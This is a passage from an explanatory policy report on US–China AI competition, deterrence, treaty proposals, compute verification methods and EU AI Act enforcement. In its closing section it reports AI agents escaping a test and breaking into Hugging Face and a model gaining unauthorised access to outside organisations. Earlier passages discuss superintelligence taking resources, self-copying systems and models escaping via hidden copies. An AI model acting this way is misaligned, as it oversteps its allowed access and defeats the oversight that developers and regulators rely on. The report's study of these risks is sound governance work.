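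Amodei's second step puts the American lead at risk. If American companies were eight months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would disappear in 16 months. Amodei wants to keep it, so his plan also depends on slowing China. In the same essay, he asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

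### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race but conclude that they are reasons not to race. They argue that a race makes sense only if superintelligence would let its owner overpower even a nuclear-armed state, and if governments know this. But a government that knew this would have good reason to attack a rival's project before the rival could finish it.

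Katzke and Futerman consider how the United States might avoid such an attack. If China didn't understand the stakes, it would leave the project alone, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but China would probably notice the enormous data centres. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the contest would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because although it stops Chinese spies from stealing American research and shrinking the lead, it also leaves China with fewer alternatives to force.

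They also argue that developers are most likely to lose control when capabilities jump suddenly, because methods that worked on one model may fail on a far stronger one. If developers did keep control, the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, so a race to protect democracy could make a coup easier.

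Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which would make restraint the better choice in every case.) A state that believes its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better if p is above one in nine, so even rough checks on a rival would be enough to justify it.

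This result depends on the assumption that being left behind is only slightly worse than racing. If a state that holds back alone gets −7 instead of 0, it needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back too. If it gets −71, it needs to be more than 90 per cent confident. Governments that fear conquest are probably closer to the second case.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows the same problem. In it, the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence. An agreement would change that choice only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent. The case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how well each side could verify the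 other's compliance.

Supporters of a race can also reply that a lead may be valuable without being decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If he is right, China has less reason to bomb an American data centre, and an American lead is less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman suppose. But coming second is also less dangerous, so there is less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

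The plan to win is also vague about what happens after victory. The United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety regime, or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and Aschenbrenner did not explain how. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks Amodei which capabilities the leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model produces military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard still agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

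### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat an attack on a rival's AI project as one of the dangers of a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of such an attack could prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. Each state expects this, which should deter it from trying.

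They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. States would also keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. The plan therefore allows rapid progress and forbids only attempts to dominate everyone else.

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But nuclear retaliation would be a terrible punishment, whereas sabotage would mostly just stop a government from getting what it wanted. If a government values a successful nuclear first strike at 100 and its own destruction at −10,000, a one per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. If it values AI dominance at 100 and the loss of a sabotaged project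 at −5, it will be deterred only if it thinks sabotage is about 95 per cent likely to succeed, or could lead to something worse than losing the project.

Rivals would also have to detect the project in time. Satellites can show them a large data centre but not what its owner is computing, and the same chips can serve ordinary customers during the day and train a new model at night. A breakthrough might also come from a better algorithm that needs no new buildings. Progress is so fast that if an intelligence agency took half a year to confirm its suspicions about a system, the rival would already have replaced it.

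Each government also needs to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but no single event marks the start of a bid for AI dominance. If states set the threshold too early, they may attack projects that were never a threat, but if they set it too late, the other side may already have a model that can defend its data centres or run from hidden copies. Governments may also set different thresholds, so one could cross another's without knowing it.

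Finally, sabotage could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They might attack if they could see that AI was rapidly improving itself, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players risk nothing in a game, so the result is only weak evidence of what governments would do.

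As a partial answer, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments clarify in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others inspect projects so that nobody mistakes an ordinary one for a bid for dominance. These measures would help, but they would make the plan much more like an arms control agreement. The threat of sabotage might then be most useful for persuading both sides to accept inspectors.

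### A shared laboratory or an inspectorate

Advocates of shared control usually take one of two organisations as their model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, builds machines that no single member could easily afford and lets scientists from all of them use the results.

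In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA with authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect AI systems, require audits and limit how developers deployed them. Companies would still own their models and keep the profits, and countries could still compete. The United States would therefore give up fairly little, but the agency could do little if a powerful state refused to cooperate. The IAEA could not stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

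A joint laboratory would remove more of the competition. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other projects and share the benefits among themselves. If the ban held, the consortium would have no rivals and so no need to cut precautions to beat them.

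CERN's ownership arrangements would not suit a joint AI laboratory. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. If an AI laboratory published a superintelligent model, every government and criminal group could use it, so the members would have to keep it secret and agree on who could run it and for what purpose. They would also have to agree on how to divide votes. Each member of CERN has one vote. American firms control about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms, and if the United States contributed in that proportion, it would be unlikely to accept the same say as China.

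Deciding who can join is just as difficult. A laboratory limited to democracies would resemble Amodei's coalition and frighten China for the same reasons. Including China would reduce that fear, but the United States would have to share the advantage that its export controls are meant to protect.

The United States faced a similar choice in 1946, when it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take over all dangerous atomic work. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Any joint AI laboratory would raise the same question of who gives up an advantage first.

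One reply is to share less, through joint research on AI safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that this might succeed even if the larger plans fail, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, whereas a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

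### A treaty to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, reject all of these plans because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers don't choose an AI system's goals directly. Training rewards useful behaviour, and the system may end up with strange goals that happened to produce it. A superintelligence with such goals would take the resources that people need, and nobody would get a second attempt at alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence and to monitor anyone who owns more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

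Two months later their colleagues published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI applications. The draft sets these limits:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 operations.
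- Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.
- Owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.

These limits are severe. The ban starts at a hundredth of the size at which President Biden's order required companies to report a training run, and at about a twentieth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. A secret cluster below the limit on unregistered chips would be very slow to reach the training limit. On the assumptions used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations.

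But better methods would gradually defeat such limits. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, then after five years 16 chips could do the work of nearly 3,900 today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Enforcing that ban would be more intrusive than counting chips, because governments would have to watch what scientists study and publish.

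The draft would also let members sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its data centre. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The draft's approach resembles MAIM, but a treaty would give everyone the same published limits and a body of inspectors, which would make mistaken attacks less likely. Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need such threats, because they think a government that understood the danger would have little reason to cheat.

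Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, both dismissed calls for a much milder slowdown (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). This could change if, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues, self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, even if they remain rivals. But leaders would have to believe in the danger, and the evidence about future systems is still uncertain.

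A long halt would also harm people by delaying medical advances. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wants companies to take more time over each advance, without halting training. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a halt is worth even a long delay in medical progress. But if the chance of disaster is low and more time would reduce it only slightly, the delay could cause more deaths than it prevents.

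### Is China racing?

All four plans assume that China is racing towards superintelligence or soon could be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge professor who helped warn about race language in 2018, thinks that American companies are racing and China isn't. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* describes a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first. China's government has indeed concentrated on adoption. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027.

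*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion. China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that the nuclear powers used in their arms race, and its leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if they were seeking a decisive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer reports, for example, that the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his view.

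The public record supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that Beijing has not organised a national race, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies lack the ambition or that the government would hold back if it had more chips. DeepSeek has said that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. A government that wanted superintelligence might also keep its plans secret. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so its emphasis on adoption may reflect that shortage as much as its preferences.

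Chinese officials and commentators mostly describe the United States as the one racing. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Amodei published his September essay, China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

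These comments appeared in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, so they show what the party wants readers to hear and may not reflect the full range of Chinese opinion. The newspaper had made the same case earlier in *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative*, which compared American restrictions on AI with the Cold War embargo on technology for socialist countries. Still, Xiang describes Amodei's plan fairly and identifies a practical problem with it, which is that China is unlikely to join the third step if it believes the first two exist to keep it behind.

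Whether China is racing affects each plan differently. If it isn't, the United States can slow down without losing its lead soon, and a sprint might provoke the competition it was meant to win. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this objection to *Situational Awareness*, arguing that the latter's story of national rivalry makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. MAIM also describes the present poorly in that case, because a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously has no reason to watch for it or sabotage it. China would give up less under a treaty to stop, since it was not pursuing superintelligence anyway, though it would still have to accept inspectors and limits on its chips.

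### What each plan gives up

| Plan | Speed | Cooperation | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win first | Little, unless the leader spends part of its lead on safety | An early agreement with China, which the plan tries to hold back | More risk of a preventive attack and of losing control of a rushed system |
| Deter | Any rapid project that rivals might see as a bid for dominance | Much of the trust between rivals, which spy on and threaten each other | Protection of data centres from sabotage, and some protection from war |
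| Share through an inspectorate | Time for inspections and audits | Little, but states must accept outside authority | Some secrecy about models and data centres |
| Share through a joint laboratory | The push that competition gives, and time to negotiate | Little among members, but outsiders may see a threat | The American lead, and secrecy between members |
| Stop | Most further progress in general-purpose AI | Little among members, but they may use force against outsiders | The chance to extend a lead, and safety from a rival that cheats undetected |

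## What rival states could safely share and check

A government that works with a rival on AI safety may make the rival's AI more capable as well as safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of technical cooperation carry little of this risk. Its main example is the United States and China. The two governments have done little together on AI, but their researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries.

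### Four risks and four areas of work

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of any joint project. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It could reveal national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. It could let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They then compare four areas of work.

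Research on verification is relatively safe for rival states to share. It develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Developers usually learn nothing new about their own system from these checks, so the checks don't help them improve it. But inspectors might learn how a data centre is secured, and a partner might hide a flaw in the verification tools that later lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

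Shared protocols also carry little risk, because they mostly set down what both sides already know. They are written procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident or what a company's safety plan should contain. The main worry is that governments will shape them to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure is riskier, because a computer cluster for safety research can also train a dangerous model. Joint model tests are riskier too, because the methods testers use to get a model's best performance often improve its performance outside the test too. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction permanently. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation in either area. Tests for false or biased answers, for instance, don't require military secrets.

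This ranking is a judgement, and it leaves out the benefits. Some exchanges are safe mainly because they convey little. If two governments write down a definition that both already use, neither loses anything, but neither is much safer. Verification research is more useful, because governments are unlikely to accept limits they can't check. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studies of verification could also serve as a guide for evaders.

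### What scientists from both sides have agreed

Prominent Chinese and Western scientists have met five times since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names four founders: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

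In March 2024 Bengio, Russell, Yao and the Canada-based computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton were among those who signed a statement in Beijing on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the statement ruled out systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, and systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

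IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice in September, asks governments to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over capabilities. It proposes international funds for research on safety and verification, and agreements on how to prepare for emergencies. It would also require developers to make a strong case that their most capable models are safe before deploying them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that participants at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai repeated an earlier call for red lines.

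The London statement of April 2026 is narrower and more urgent. The scientists warned that within a year, criminals and terrorists with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The English text published by Tsinghua AIR (2026) also calls for testing before release once a model's hacking ability passes a threshold, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

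A larger group has agreed on research priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 that produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They agreed that researchers should work on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after deployment and preparing society for failures. They also wrote that rivals can share some safety research without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety. One of their priorities is hardware that lets a state prove it is keeping a promise without revealing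 secrets.

These documents show that experts in both countries see similar dangers, but don't bind any government. Staff of a Chinese state think tank and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed to the 2026 consensus, but the list of contributors does not include the American institute. The documents are also less independent of one another than they look. Bengio and Bucknall, for example, worked on the 2026 consensus and the paper about rivals.

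Tsinghua University's centre for security studies, CISS, argues that the obstacles to cooperation against cyberattacks and biological misuse are now more political than technical. That is plausible when both governments fear the same criminals, but checking each other's laboratories is technically much harder.

### A hard case: tests for dangerous abilities

Suppose American and Chinese officials both want to know whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. They could safely agree on a test method, because it would contain no secret biology. Testers might give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, ask both to plan the same laboratory procedure, and have experts mark the plans without knowing who wrote them.

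The test questions are harder to share. Good questions cover the steps at which would-be attackers usually fail, so a full set amounts to a list of those steps. Cyberattack tests that use unpatched flaws or copies of real networks raise the same problem. Detailed results are sensitive too, because a thief could use them to judge whether the model is worth stealing. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a numerical test also gives anyone who wants a dangerous ability a target.

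Rival states could safely share only their testing methods and perhaps a one-line verdict, such as whether a model is above an agreed danger level. The London statement fits this arrangement, since it calls for the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models. But a government that receives only a verdict has to trust its rival's honesty and competence.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test AI models with less need for trust. The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside. The tester and the developer each check this fingerprint and approve the code. The tester then uploads its secret questions, and the developer uploads its secret model. The enclave runs the test,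 releases only the agreed output and shuts down.

A pilot tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. AVERI, an American research institute, handled the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content. The pilot was a considerable advance on a 2024 trial, which had involved only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

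The pilot falls well short of what Washington and Beijing would need. Enclaves are secure only if the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider don't collude. Intel and Nvidia made the chips, while Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped to verify the enclave, so China would have to trust three American companies. AVERI also accepted that it couldn't fully inspect private code in Google's software. The model ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips.

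AVERI's staff read the answers in the pilot, but a developer would not want a rival's biologists to read what its model knows about viruses. Software inside the enclave could grade the answers and release only a total score, but the automatic grader in the international network's language tests missed more than half of the unacceptable Japanese answers.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

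According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors verifying an AI agreement have to check both that what a country declares about its large-scale AI computing is true and that it has left nothing out.

A country would begin by declaring the serial number, owner and location of each of its AI chips. Inspectors could check this list against manufacturers' records, because few companies make the chips and their main components. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data that identify which companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. An inventory can reveal that chips are missing, but it doesn't show what any chip is being used for. It also discloses how much computing power a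 country has and where, which its armed forces may want to hide.

Satellites can find large undeclared sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes, along with how long a training run would take at each if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
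|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large towers or water-cooled plant, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 80 years |

In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single test, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A government that disguised a site might hide 10,000 chips or more, though they think it would struggle to hide 100,000.

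### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can't examine every declared chip, but a random sample may be enough. Suppose 1 per cent of a country's chips were used in a banned training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that none was used in the run is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was. A sample of 300 works about equally well whether the country owns 100,000 chips or ten million.

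This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the list of chips is complete, that the country can't predict or influence the selection, and that every chip used in the run still carries evidence that the inspectors recognise. If only half of the chips used in the run carry such evidence, the chance of detection falls to 78 per cent. If the run instead used 0.1 per cent of the chips, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again. If the run used only chips missing from the list, the chance is zero.

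Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory as evidence for inspectors. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. Shavit calculates that if the world had ten million H100s, inspectors would need roughly 6,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10^26 operations within a month of its end. A run 50 times smaller would require about 300,000.

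The owner of a data centre could remove any storage from the selected machines and send the machines to a neutral site, which would keep inspectors out of the data centre and away from its security systems.

### Checking what the chips did

A country that declares a training run has to show that its declaration is accurate. The developer would keep a record of the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would choose a few stretches of the run at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check whether they got the same result.

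If the developer invented a tenth of the record, inspectors who checked ten random stretches would have a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of finding only genuine ones. *SciCheck* (2026) reports a trial of this method in which 31 to 49 per cent of such forgeries passed, depending on the model, and none passed when half the record was false. The forgeries were crude, since the weights didn't change at all during the invented stretches, so a skilled forger might do better. Inspectors would need to check 29 stretches to have a 95 per cent chance of catching even a crude forgery of a tenth of the record.

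Repeating a developer's calculation to check it requires the data and weights that the developer most wants to protect. Shavit proposes giving inspectors fingerprints of the files instead of the files, and Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the work on a small cluster that both sides guard. Neither precaution helps inspectors find a run that the developer never recorded.

Devices attached to a declared data centre might reveal such a run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes network taps that record fingerprints of all data going in and out. Inspectors could later compare these fingerprints with the operator's account. The taps would not help inspectors find undeclared sites.

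Power meters are simpler but easier to fool. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the inspector sees only the total power draw, while the operator controls the work, the number formats and the chip speed. Suppose the declared work normally draws 10 megawatts. If the operator finds a way to do it with 8, it can use the other 2 for secret work, and the meter will still show 10.

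### Location checks and whistleblowers

A location check tests whether a chip is still roughly where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow the area.

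Remote checks of chips' locations could expose chips smuggled abroad, and inspectors could investigate any that stop responding. The checks reveal a data centre's approximate position but not what its chips are being used for, so they can't detect a banned training run or a foreign customer who rents the chips over the internet. Someone who extracted a chip's key could also use it to impersonate the chip from another location. Even so, seven of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would keep a register of chip locations.

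Whistleblowers can report hidden sites as well as secret work at declared ones, and they need no new technology. If 100 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95 per cent. With ten people it is 26 per cent, so small projects are less likely to be exposed. A government can also choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues therefore consider the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear. They want confidential channels with a narrow scope because whistleblowers might also reveal secrets unrelated to a violation.

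### Whether the checks are good enough

Chatham House calls enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present", partly because China won't give outsiders access to weights and training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that chips aren't yet reliable enough for a treaty at measuring their own use or proving that a training run followed the rules. Baker and colleagues expect countries to be able to get around both chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

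Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could provide some assurance with little preparation. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, wants Chinese and American scientists to work out independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. Baker and colleagues also see a commercial benefit. If the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might be able to relax some of its bans on selling them.

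Much of this disagreement depends on what an agreement would forbid. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that 100 hidden chips could reach in ten months. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set the limit at 10^27. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach that limit, while one with 100,000 could reach it in ten months but would be hard to conceal. Governments could therefore check the higher limit fairly well with satellites, chip records and whistleblowers, without seeing anyone's model weights.

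Chatham House's point about secrecy is therefore a stronger objection to strict limits, or to rules about what a model can do, than to a cap on the largest training runs. Chatham House also argues that the United States sees little reason to bind its own companies, an objection that applies to any limit. A high cap would become less useful as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

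Rival states have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others would see. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends that AI inspections also be randomly timed and made at short notice, to prevent cover-ups.

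Checking AI is harder than counting missiles, because a legal chip can run a forbidden program, whereas an extra missile is itself a violation. A country can also copy a finished model to another site within hours, so inspectors who discover the training run a month later may be too late to contain the model. Shavit's solution is to flag training runs once they reach a fraction of the forbidden size, which requires inspecting more chips.

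The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frontier at which the other country stopped. If secret work would take a year at first, it might take six months once computing power has doubled, leaving the other side half as long to notice and react. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until month 18.9, though that figure depends on the example's assumptions. The mechanism gives negotiators a reason to limit the production of new chips as well as the use of existing ones.

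## European rules, technical standards and the United Nations, 2024 to 2026

No treaty yet includes any of these checks on chips and training runs. The existing common rules require less, and most were developed outside the United States. The European Union (EU) passed a binding law in 2024, and standards bodies are writing voluntary specifications. The United Nations and China have each set up a forum for countries that the smaller Western-led groups left out.

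### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly if they pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. On the assumptions used earlier, 32,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about nine days.

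The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks. The duties apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based.

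Under the EU AI Act, a developer can release a model without permission and answer to regulators afterwards. This delays developers less than licensing would, but people may already be using a dangerous model when officials first examine it.

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice. They finished it in July 2025, after about ten months of work and comments from around 1,000 participants. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to decide in advance which risks they would not accept and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time they release it. In most cases they must also let outside evaluators test the model. They must report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

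Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing offers limited protection, because the code does not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies.

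### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

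Earlier in 2026, without these powers, the Commission had depended on each company's goodwill for access to its models. Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Mythos, its model that could exploit software flaws on its own. The company declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI was more forthcoming with its own model.

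That summer OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews reported that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The AI Office had sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

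In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months of enforcement, the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered a model off the market.

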